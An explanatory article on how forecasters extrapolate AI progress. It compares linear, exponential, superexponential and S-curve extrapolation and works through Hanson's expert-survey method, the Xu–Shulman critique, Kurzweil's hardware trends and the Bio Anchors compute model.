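# Linear and compounding forecasts of AI progress

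## What it means to extrapolate AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress usually give the year by which AI systems will reach some milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. Most forecasters arrive at that year by extrapolation, which means taking something that has already been changing and extending it into the future. This has produced very different answers. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the computing power of the human brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, combined that figure with Moore's law (the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips) and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from AI experts' own judgements of past progress and got a century or longer. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts Kurzweil's method of extrapolating the supply of computing power with Hanson's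 method of extrapolating AI ability. Each forecaster also had to choose the shape of the curve, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the data do.

### The parts of a forecast

An extrapolation needs a quantity, a record of its past values, a rule for extending that record, and a threshold value that represents the milestone being forecast.

Suppose a system scores 1 on a test, 2 the next year and 4 the year after, and a forecaster wants to predict when it will reach 64. A straight line through the last two scores rises 2 points a year, so it covers the remaining 60 points in 30 years. But the score has also doubled every year, and if it keeps doubling, it will reach 64 in 4 years (8, 16, 32, 64). Here the doubling rule is better supported, because it fits all three scores, while the straight line would put the first at 0 instead of 1. Real records are noisier, and how well each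 rule fits them is often much weaker evidence for choosing between the two.

### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary graph, where each centimetre up the vertical axis adds the same amount, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 curves upward. On a logarithmic scale, each centimetre multiplies the value by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, and the doubling series becomes a straight line. This is because the base-2 logarithm of a number is the number of doublings needed to reach it from 1, so the logarithms of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

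"Progress is linear" is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the quantity being measured. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts exponential growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This is equivalent to fitting an exponential to the horizon itself, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains. A measure of capability can also rise linearly while the resources used grow exponentially. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rising by a steady 14 points a year while the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year.

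Choosing a scale also means deciding which increases to treat as equal. A logarithmic chart gives every tenfold increase the same height, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

### Four shapes

Linear extrapolation means assuming the same absolute gain every year. It is a natural method for people who start by judging how far AI has come, as Hanson did. Erdil says that economists often favour extending past capabilities.

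Exponential extrapolation, or compounding, means assuming the same percentage gain every year. People who work from measured trends tend to use it, including economists who study the falling cost of technologies and METR, the research non-profit that produced the time-horizon figures.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Forecasters who use it mostly expect AI to speed up AI research. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents an extreme version in which the curve rises without limit as a fixed date approaches.

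The S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. It appeals to people who suspect that present methods will reach a limit. Ge and colleagues argue that the data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth.

Each shape gives its own date for the toy score, starting from 4:

| Rule | What happens after the score of 4 | Years to reach 64 |
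|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 more points every year | 30 |
| Exponential | One doubling every year | 4 |
| Superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | About 3.1 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100 | Near-doubling at first, then flattening | About 5.4 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 50 | Near-doubling at first, then flattening | Never |

If each doubling in the superexponential row keeps taking 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into the next nine years. Most real quantities cannot become infinite, so a curve like this has to fail before its end date, and we cannot tell from the past data when it will.

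S-curves are also hard to extrapolate, because long before the inflection point they are almost exactly exponential. The usual formula is x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where x is the quantity, t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point, when the curve is at half its ceiling and gaining the most per year. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100 passes through 1.03, 2.04 and 4 in the three years on record, and the one with a ceiling of 50 passes through 1.06, 2.08 and 4. No real test score is precise enough to tell either from 1, 2, 4, yet the first curve reaches the milestone in under six years and the second never does. Ge and colleagues concede that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. Anyone who prefers one of them needs a reason from outside the curve, such as a view about what causes the growth and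 whether that cause can last.

### From a rate to a date

Under compounding, the date follows from two numbers:

years to milestone = ln(M) / ln(g)

M is the required multiple, which is the threshold divided by today's value. The yearly multiple, g, is the factor by which the quantity grows in one year: 2 for a doubling, 1.5 for growth of 50%. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer if top and bottom share it. The formula comes from asking how many years t make g^t equal to M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(g) = ln(M), and dividing by ln(g) leaves t. For the toy score M is 64/4 = 16 and g is 2, so the wait is 2.77/0.69, or 4 years. (For a straight line the calculation is simpler: the number of points still missing, divided by the yearly gain.)

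Setting M to 2 gives the doubling time. A quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles in ln(2)/ln(5) = 0.43 years, a little over five months.

With compounding growth, the wait for a milestone depends on the logarithm of M, so a mistaken threshold has a limited effect on the forecast. If the milestone needs ten times more than the forecaster thought, a quantity growing fivefold a year arrives 1.4 years late, and one doubling every year arrives 3.3 years late. On the straight line in the toy example, raising the threshold from 64 to 640 lengthens the wait from 30 years to 318. A mistaken growth rate affects the forecast more. If growth is about 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, the wait for any milestone doubles, because the logarithm of 2.2 is about half that of 5.

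Extrapolation also depends on whether deviations from a trend are temporary or lasting. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) write the exponential law for the cost of a technology as p = p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost, p is the cost after t years, and μ is the rate of change, which corresponds to ln(g) and is negative when the cost is falling. They model the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's value plus μ plus a random shock. Each shock shifts the values for all later years, so forecast errors grow with distance even if the forecaster knows μ exactly. The more common approach fits a line and treats deviations from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short spans. If it also describes AI progress better, a fitted line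 understates the uncertainty of distant forecasts.

### The inputs to AI progress

Many forecasters extrapolate trends in the inputs to AI instead of its test scores. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute, one of these inputs, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). It depends on how much a developer spends and how much computation a dollar buys.

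Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports for training compute. The match is rough because the figures do not all cover the same period. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending would account for about three quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper hardware for the rest.

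The other inputs are algorithms and data. The quantity of data helps determine training compute, which for a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. The quality of the data affects how much a model learns from a given amount of compute. Forecasters usually count that effect as algorithmic progress, meaning gains in training efficiency from better methods and data rather than from more or cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" because most of the gain may come from data.

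### Training efficiency and sample efficiency

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as the fixed level. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs only until they matched that accuracy, and found that by 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

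Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to learn something to a fixed level. It contributes to training efficiency, but the two can improve by different amounts. Hernandez and Brown split their result into the number of passes through the training images and the compute per pass. GoogLeNet, a design of the mid-2010s, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so total compute fell only 4.3-fold. Fewer passes also didn't mean fewer distinct images, because every design had the same collection to learn from. Whether AI can learn a new job from a handful of examples is a question of sample efficiency, and a large gain in training efficiency may be weak evidence about it.

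Both definitions rely on "a fixed level of performance". *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the concern that the measured rate could vary with the benchmark used to set that level.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in training efficiency since a base year. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on the AlexNet test had improved 25-fold by 2018. Developers had more compute and got more from each unit, so Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two gains to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They described this as the more speculative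 part of their work, and it assumes that gains on one image test carry over to the largest systems of the day.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for language models. It defines effective data as D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀)), where D is the amount of training data, Y the current year, Y₀ the base year and β′ the yearly rate at which better methods increase the effective data from the same text. Effective parameters have the same form. Since compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods alone double both effective data and effective parameters every two years, effective compute doubles every year.

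The years-to-milestone formula then gives the time that better algorithms would save. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would take 4.3 years to reach if physical compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms did not improve. If training efficiency also tripled every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and the milestone would take 2.6 years.

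That calculation treats the two growth rates as independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new training method as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old one reaches with C. The gain can therefore depend on the size of the training run. For example, a method might save a factor of 5 in a small run and a factor of 50 in a large one. Measured efficiency would then improve whenever developers bought more compute, even if nobody invented a new method, and a freeze in spending would slow the growth of both compute and efficiency.

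### A complete forecast, and its weakest part

Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach interactive model* estimated when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model multiplied projected spending by the computation a dollar buys and by algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP for each future year. The inputs compounded at first but had limits, so their growth followed something like S-curves. For example, spending on one training run could not exceed a set share of world output. Epoch ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and counted the runs in which effective FLOP had passed the threshold for transformative AI by a given year. The median date was 2029, and the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084.

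The threshold was the least well-supported part. Epoch based it on the computation needed to write text that a human judge could not distinguish from a real scientific paper, and called its parameter choices "illustrative and highly speculative guesses". Thresholds based on the brain have a similar weakness. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP over the billion seconds to age 30. The largest training runs had passed that total about two years before he wrote, without producing human-level AI. He concluded that AI algorithms were still worse than the brain's in many domains. The threshold had therefore left out the difference in algorithms, which was the hardest part to estimate.

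Erdil nonetheless prefers this kind of reasoning for tasks that AI systems can barely do. Their scores on such tasks are near zero, so there is no trend to extend, and a straight line might put success centuries away. As an example of what extrapolation misses, he cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which does not include programming, mathematics or question answering. Once systems have some minimal competence, he thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method.

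## Extending expert judgement in a straight line

Robin Hanson's forecast extrapolates linearly from experts' impressions of progress, rather than from benchmark scores or compute figures. He asked people who had worked in AI for about 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time, then divided the 20 years by their answer to estimate how long the full distance would take. If a subfield has covered 10% of the distance, the total is 200 years, and 180 of them remain. An answer of 5% leaves 380 years out of 400.

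### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human level in the two decades since his first paper there, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other long-serving researchers at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries".

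Over the next five years, Hanson asked the same question of researchers he met at talks and workshops. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, and Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a field around whatever went well.

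Dividing by a small percentage makes the forecast very sensitive to the expert's answer. Cardie's 20% implies that reaching human level takes 100 years in total, and Husfeldt's 0.5% implies at least 4,000. Choosing 5% instead of 10% moves the date by two centuries, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell the two apart by introspection. Some answers also didn't fit the question. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had already passed human level 20 years earlier. Peter Norvig said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists Norvig's answer without a percentage because it "seems hard to fit into this framework".

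A forecaster also has to decide how many subfields must reach human level before AI as a whole counts as human-level. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of them would take two to four centuries to reach that level, and he expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer because it would need human-level ability in most of them.

### A larger survey

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. It asked each to compare the state of their area when they started working in it, its state at the time of the survey, and the state needed for roughly human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used 107 of these answers, and those of Hanson's 15 or so experts, to estimate the number of years from 2020 to human-level AI ("HLAI"). It counted human-level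 AI as arriving when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about a narrow subfield | 44 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 |

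The 372-year figure looks more precise than it is. A single answer of 5% given in 2012 implies 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 years already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves exactly 372.

The same method gives estimates from 24 to 372 years, depending on who answers. Much of the spread correlates with experience. Hanson interviewed only people with two decades in their field, while most of the 2016 respondents had spent less than ten years in theirs. But the 142-year figure for veterans is weak evidence, because it comes from only eight people. The last two rows are also hard to reconcile. The respondents' answers put human-level machine learning in general 12 years earlier than human-level performance in the subfields, though the former would presumably require the latter.

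Experience would matter in this way if progress had been speeding up. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years and human level is 16 times today's ability, so the field will reach it in 20 years. A researcher who joined 20 years ago has seen the field cover about 6% of the distance to human level and, by Hanson's method, would forecast another 320 years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen it cover about 3% and would forecast another 150 years. Both forecasts are far too late, and the veteran's is worse because it averages in the slow early years.

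In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. So did four of the nine Hanson experts (44%) whose view on this AI Impacts could record. Three of those four, who answered in 2015 and 2016, said that progress had sped up only in the last two to five years, roughly since AlexNet. Acceleration probably does not explain the whole gap between veterans' and newcomers' forecasts, however. The veteran's forecast is about twice as long as the newcomer's in the example above, but it was nearly six times as long in the survey. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, but its data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

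### The case for a straight line

The best argument for Hanson's method is that exponential growth in computation had apparently produced only steady progress in AI. Between 1992 and 2012, the computation available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about 1,000. If ability had grown in proportion, people in the field would almost certainly have noticed the acceleration, but most of Hanson's early respondents, asked in 2012, saw none.

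This is what one would see if returns to computation are logarithmic, meaning that each multiplication of the input by a given factor adds the same amount of ability. Write ability as a = k × ln(C), where C is compute and k is a constant. If compute grows by a factor g every year, then after t years C = C₀ × g^t, and

a = k × ln(C₀) + k × ln(g) × t

The first term is fixed and the second grows in proportion to t, so ability rises in a straight line as long as compute keeps compounding. On this view, the linear forecast already includes exponential hardware growth, so bending the curve upward would count that growth twice.

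Hanson has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most take too much computing to explore on existing machines. Better hardware would let researchers try more of them, so algorithms would improve at a pace set by hardware.

A current version of the argument doesn't use the experts' percentages, but still holds that progress is logarithmic in resources. Its proponents say AI progress is therefore linear, because those resources are growing exponentially. Many benchmark scores rise in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, at least until models approach the maximum, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar linear pattern, with steady gains each year. Proponents treat the time horizon as an exception. They also consider the exponential growth in AI companies' revenue and funding weak evidence about ability, since any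 new technology grows exponentially in its first years on the market.

This version predicts that when money runs short, progress will slow but not stop, because chips will continue to get cheaper. One estimate is that progress will fall to about a third of its earlier rate at some point between 2029 and 2032, so that an improvement like that of the previous two and a half years would take about eight. The growth rates in the previous section give a slightly larger effect. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and since ln(5) is about four times ln(1.5), linear progress would fall to about a quarter of its earlier rate.

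The link to compute also means that Hanson's estimate of centuries depends on how fast compute grows, so a forecaster who accepts logarithmic returns has to forecast compute before forecasting a date. His experts saw 5–10% of progress per thousandfold increase in compute, which took 20 years at the time. At fivefold growth a year, it takes 4.3 years. If the same 5–10% still comes with each thousandfold increase, the remaining time falls from 180–380 years to about 39–82 years. Nobody could sustain fivefold growth for that long, so on these assumptions the real answer would lie somewhere between these two ranges.

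*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. It combines a model linking the horizon to compute with OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own projections to 2030. With the expected slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is greater for longer tasks and stricter reliability requirements. The scenario is mainly illustrative, and it takes the link between compute and ability as given.

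### What 372 more years of past trends would mean

The most thorough objection to Hanson's estimate comes from Mark Xu, who based it on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. It begins with the example of a savings account, in which one dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to become $1 billion but only 24 more to become $10 billion. If a saver aiming for $10 billion checks the balance in year 217 and uses Hanson's method, dividing the elapsed time by the fraction of the target reached, the forecast is a total of 2,174 years. That is nine times the true figure of about 241.

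The same division works if the saver measures progress by the logarithm of wealth. Ten billion dollars is ten factors of ten above one dollar, so a tenth of the way is $10, which the account reaches after about 24 years. Multiplying 24 by ten gives the right total, about 240 years. Linear extrapolation is safe only with a measure that grows by equal amounts in equal times, and an expert's sense of "how far we have come" may not be such a measure.

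A defender of logarithmic returns would say that it is. Experts felt steady progress while compute grew exponentially, so their percentages already behave like the logarithm of wealth. Xu and Shulman's second step accepts this and works out what it implies. To extend past progress for 372 years is to assume that business continues as usual, and business as usual included enormous growth in computation. They counted two sources of future growth:

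- World output grows 3.5% a year. If developers keep spending the same share of it on the largest training run, the budget grows by a factor of about 10⁵ over 372 years.
- The price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that happens about 48 times, so each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much.

Together these give 10⁵³ times more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Xu and Shulman wrote, with about 10²³ FLOP, so the largest training run of the 2390s would use about 10⁷⁶ FLOP. They call this conservative because it ignores the rapid rise in the share of the economy that goes to AI. A cruder calculation, which repeats the thousandfold growth of the earlier 20 years 18.6 times, gives about 10⁵⁶ times more compute.

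No computer on Earth could carry this out by ordinary means. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would power roughly 10⁵⁵ erasures at room temperature. Xu and Shulman accept that their extrapolation exceeds physical limits. A defender of Hanson might even see this as support for the slow view, since progress would stall once hardware stopped improving.

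Xu and Shulman rule out that option in their third step. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than the Hanson figure of 10⁷⁶ FLOP, and because it worked by blind trial and error, deliberate design ought to need even less. They treat about 10⁴³ FLOP as an evolutionary amount of compute, which makes the Hanson figure too high by a factor of around 10³³. They conclude that if experts' percentages imply a requirement that large, the percentages cannot be a straight-line measure of the distance.

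The estimate for evolution is the weakest number here. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a response to a forecast called Bio Anchors that uses evolution in the same way, argues that the usual estimate may be vastly too low. The 372-year figure would be defensible only if that estimate were too low by more than 30 orders of magnitude. On the same trends, the 142-year figure from the 2016 veterans implies about 10⁴³ FLOP, which Xu and Shulman call "more arguable but still extremely high". A much larger estimate for evolution would make the 142-year figure easier to defend.

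Xu and Shulman think that experts assign most of the percentage points of progress to the last few orders of magnitude of input. Their example is the chimpanzee, which appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time and more than 90% of the growth in brain size, and whose brain is smaller than a human's by less than a factor of ten. Yet few researchers would describe a chimpanzee-level AI as 90% of the way to human ability. If AI development is similar, researchers could honestly report 5% progress in their field after decades of work, and the field could still reach human ability soon afterwards. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one case, and brains may be a poor guide to how machine abilities build up.

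The argument applies differently to the shorter survey results. The 32-year estimate for machine learning as a whole comes from people who had recently seen very fast growth in spending. Compute in the largest runs had been growing about tenfold a year, and no one could keep that up for 30 years. A straight line through those years may overestimate future progress, even if progress comes to feel faster near the end. Xu and Shulman still expect some further acceleration, but they do not say how it would balance against slower growth in compute.

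### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The calculation shows something absurd only if a lack of compute has held AI research back. A critic can answer that even with unlimited computers, nobody in 1992 would have known how to build a human-level AI, and perhaps nobody would know today. On this view, the 372 years are the time researchers need to reach a certain number of insights, and growth in hardware doesn't shorten it.

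In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) describes a similar dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the Bio Anchors forecast. In Alexander's telling, Yudkowsky thinks human research and evolution design things so differently that we can learn little about how much compute one needs from how much the other needs. Open Philanthropy's side replies that its model already accounts for better algorithms, by assuming they halve the compute needed every two to three years. Alexander grants that computation is useless without understanding, but thinks the two can partly substitute for each other.

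Adding the algorithmic term makes Hanson's position harder to defend, because halving the compute requirement every three years for 372 years means 124 halvings, or a further factor of about 10³⁷ in effective compute. But the critic's main point is that without some missing ideas, systems trained with the old methods might never reach the goal at any practical scale. A steady halving rate represents only gradual savings, so it cannot account for this possibility.

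Evolution also limits this reply, because it produced intelligence without any understanding of it. A large enough search can therefore replace insight in principle, though in practice it would need about 10⁴³ FLOP and an environment that selects for intelligence. If compute grew from GPT-3's level along Xu and Shulman's trends, that much would be available after about 140 years. Before then, a shortage of ideas could hold AI back, and their argument does not rule this out. After that, such a shortage is a much less plausible obstacle. The argument is therefore strong against the estimate of 372 years, but on its own it does not show that human-level AI will come within a few decades.

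Recent estimates treat compute and software as the two main inputs to AI progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports two researchers' judgement that software accounts for about half of recent progress, and its author arrives at a similar figure. Some of that half may also depend on compute, since certain better methods save more in larger training runs. However, these estimates describe progress along the current path and don't show whether it leads to human-level AI without a further idea.

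The reply also creates a problem for anyone defending the straight line. The case for logarithmic returns assumes that hardware drives progress, because it attributes steady progress in ability to exponential growth in hardware. If ideas drive progress instead, a defender needs some other reason to expect insights to arrive at a constant rate for centuries. Hanson thinks algorithms follow hardware, so he has to accept the figure of 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

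### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

A psychological explanation for long linear forecasts is that people are bad at continuing exponential curves. In the experiment usually cited for this, from 1975, the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend an exponentially growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

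Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe participants' answers with a simple formula. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, when the true series is y = e^(bx), people respond as though it were α × e^(βbx), with α close to 1 and β typically below 0.2. Participants did compound, but at a fraction of the true rate. With β at 0.2, someone who should predict 148-fold growth predicts about 2.7-fold. The same paper found that showing people longer series did not improve their predictions.

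Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original experiment "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers have kept citing it without checking. The general finding does not depend on that experiment, however. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments with both experts and laypeople. Both groups clearly underestimated total growth when the annual rate was above 1%, though experts did so by less. Econlib (2009) reports that around nine in ten participants guessed too low when the right answer was 238.64%, the total growth from 5% a year over 25 years. Adding 5% 25 times would have given 125%.

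How growth is presented strongly affects how much people underestimate it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the COVID-19 epidemic. Participants underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale, and forecasts from logarithmic graphs were much more accurate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they stated growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage rate. Education is a weaker remedy, since their participants still showed the bias despite being highly educated and aware of it.

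These findings may not apply to AI researchers. In the experiments, participants extended a series whose rule the experimenter knew. Hanson's experts only gave a percentage, and Hanson chose to do the division himself. His forecast could be wrong even if their percentages were accurate, as with the saver who correctly reports having a tenth of the money. A low guess is also not always a mistake outside the laboratory. Schonger and Sele point out that most real exponential growth eventually meets a limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. An expert who guesses below a steep trend may be allowing for such a limit.

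The 2016 survey hints at the bias more directly. AI Impacts also asked respondents how many years it would take for human-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of existing. Their median answer, counted from 2020, was 36 years, the same as the straight-line estimate calculated from their percentages. Yet two-thirds of them had said that progress was accelerating, and if they had carried that acceleration forward, their direct forecasts would probably have been shorter than the straight-line ones. Perhaps they noticed the acceleration but still extrapolated in a straight line. They may also have expected the last stretch to be harder, or thought the direct question required more than human-level performance in a typical subfield. The answers were less consistent when AI Impacts asked about dates in other ways.

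## The case for steady compounding

To replace Hanson's straight line with a curve, a forecaster needs something in AI that grows by a steady percentage and a reason to expect that growth to continue. Ray Kurzweil looked at the history of computing hardware. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked at the resources used to train a model, and METR later looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete.

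### Kurzweil's argument and Allen's reply

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) blamed the failure of most long-range technology forecasts on the "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that progress will continue at its current pace. He thought people naturally make this mistake because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight and they judge the pace of change mainly by the last few years. He argued instead for a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising.

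Kurzweil's example was a Nobel laureate who had told a panel that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that they needed a hundred years of progress at the 2001 rate, but he believed that the rate doubled every decade, so he expected them to take only 25 years. His figure fits a calculation that applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and the last 40 in half of the third. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the same progress takes about 30 years.

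Kurzweil also argued that progress compounds because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but he expected another to replace it. As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, using five kinds of hardware from mechanical devices to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the doubling time shrank, Kurzweil was claiming superexponential growth, which is faster than steady compounding.

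The hardware record is the solid part of his case. The claim that the pace of overall progress doubles every decade is much harder to check, because overall progress has no unit comparable to operations per dollar.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in 2011 that better hardware would not be enough to produce human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that it would also take software, and that writing this software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a working duplicate of one, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought all of these unlikely by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given for the singularity. He also argued that science advances irregularly and meets a "complexity brake", because each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it.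 The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that closer study of the brain keeps finding more variation among neurons.

AI Impacts points out that Allen gave no measured rates. Slow progress may still reach a distant goal by 2045, and nobody can tell whether it will without comparable measures of the distance and the speed. A complexity brake is also compatible with steady compounding. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, but the field doubles its work on a fixed schedule, advances keep arriving at a fixed rate. The brake slows progress only when effort stops growing fast enough to offset it. AI developers have since made a lot of progress by building systems from scratch, without the detailed understanding of the brain that Allen thought was so far off.

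### Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model used units that someone could later check. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, she asked how many FLOP it would take to train a human-level AI and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much compute.

She had no direct way to measure the requirement, so she made several guesses from biology and took a weighted average. One guess was that an AI as capable as a human would need computing capacity similar to a human brain's. Her median came to about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to an earlier Astral Codex Ten post. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³, so developers were 12 orders of magnitude short.

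Cotra then projected how quickly developers would close the gap. She estimated the growth in spending on training, the fall in the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which together gave the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take 12 years to close. Cotra spread probability over a wide range of compute requirements, and her median date for human-level AI was in the early 2050s.

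Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised version in 2023. He added a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. He also guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI in about 2034 and then spend far more on it. Astral Codex Ten called that date much too conservative the same year.

### How the assumptions compare with later data

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of his findings also apply to Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten reports that both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3x a year, while Epoch's figure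 was 3x.

On Epoch's numbers, physical compute grows 3.6x a year, and combining that with algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow about 10.7x. (The 3.6x is lower than the fivefold growth that Epoch reports for leading language models, perhaps because Crox's comparison includes projections.)

Cotra had warned her readers about the algorithmic estimate. She had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main parts. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. She also had a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, which suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months, or gains of 1.3x to 1.9x a year.

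She then moved her own estimate towards the slow end. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image classification, but could not directly optimise the cost of a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. These reasons were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the rest came from her source.

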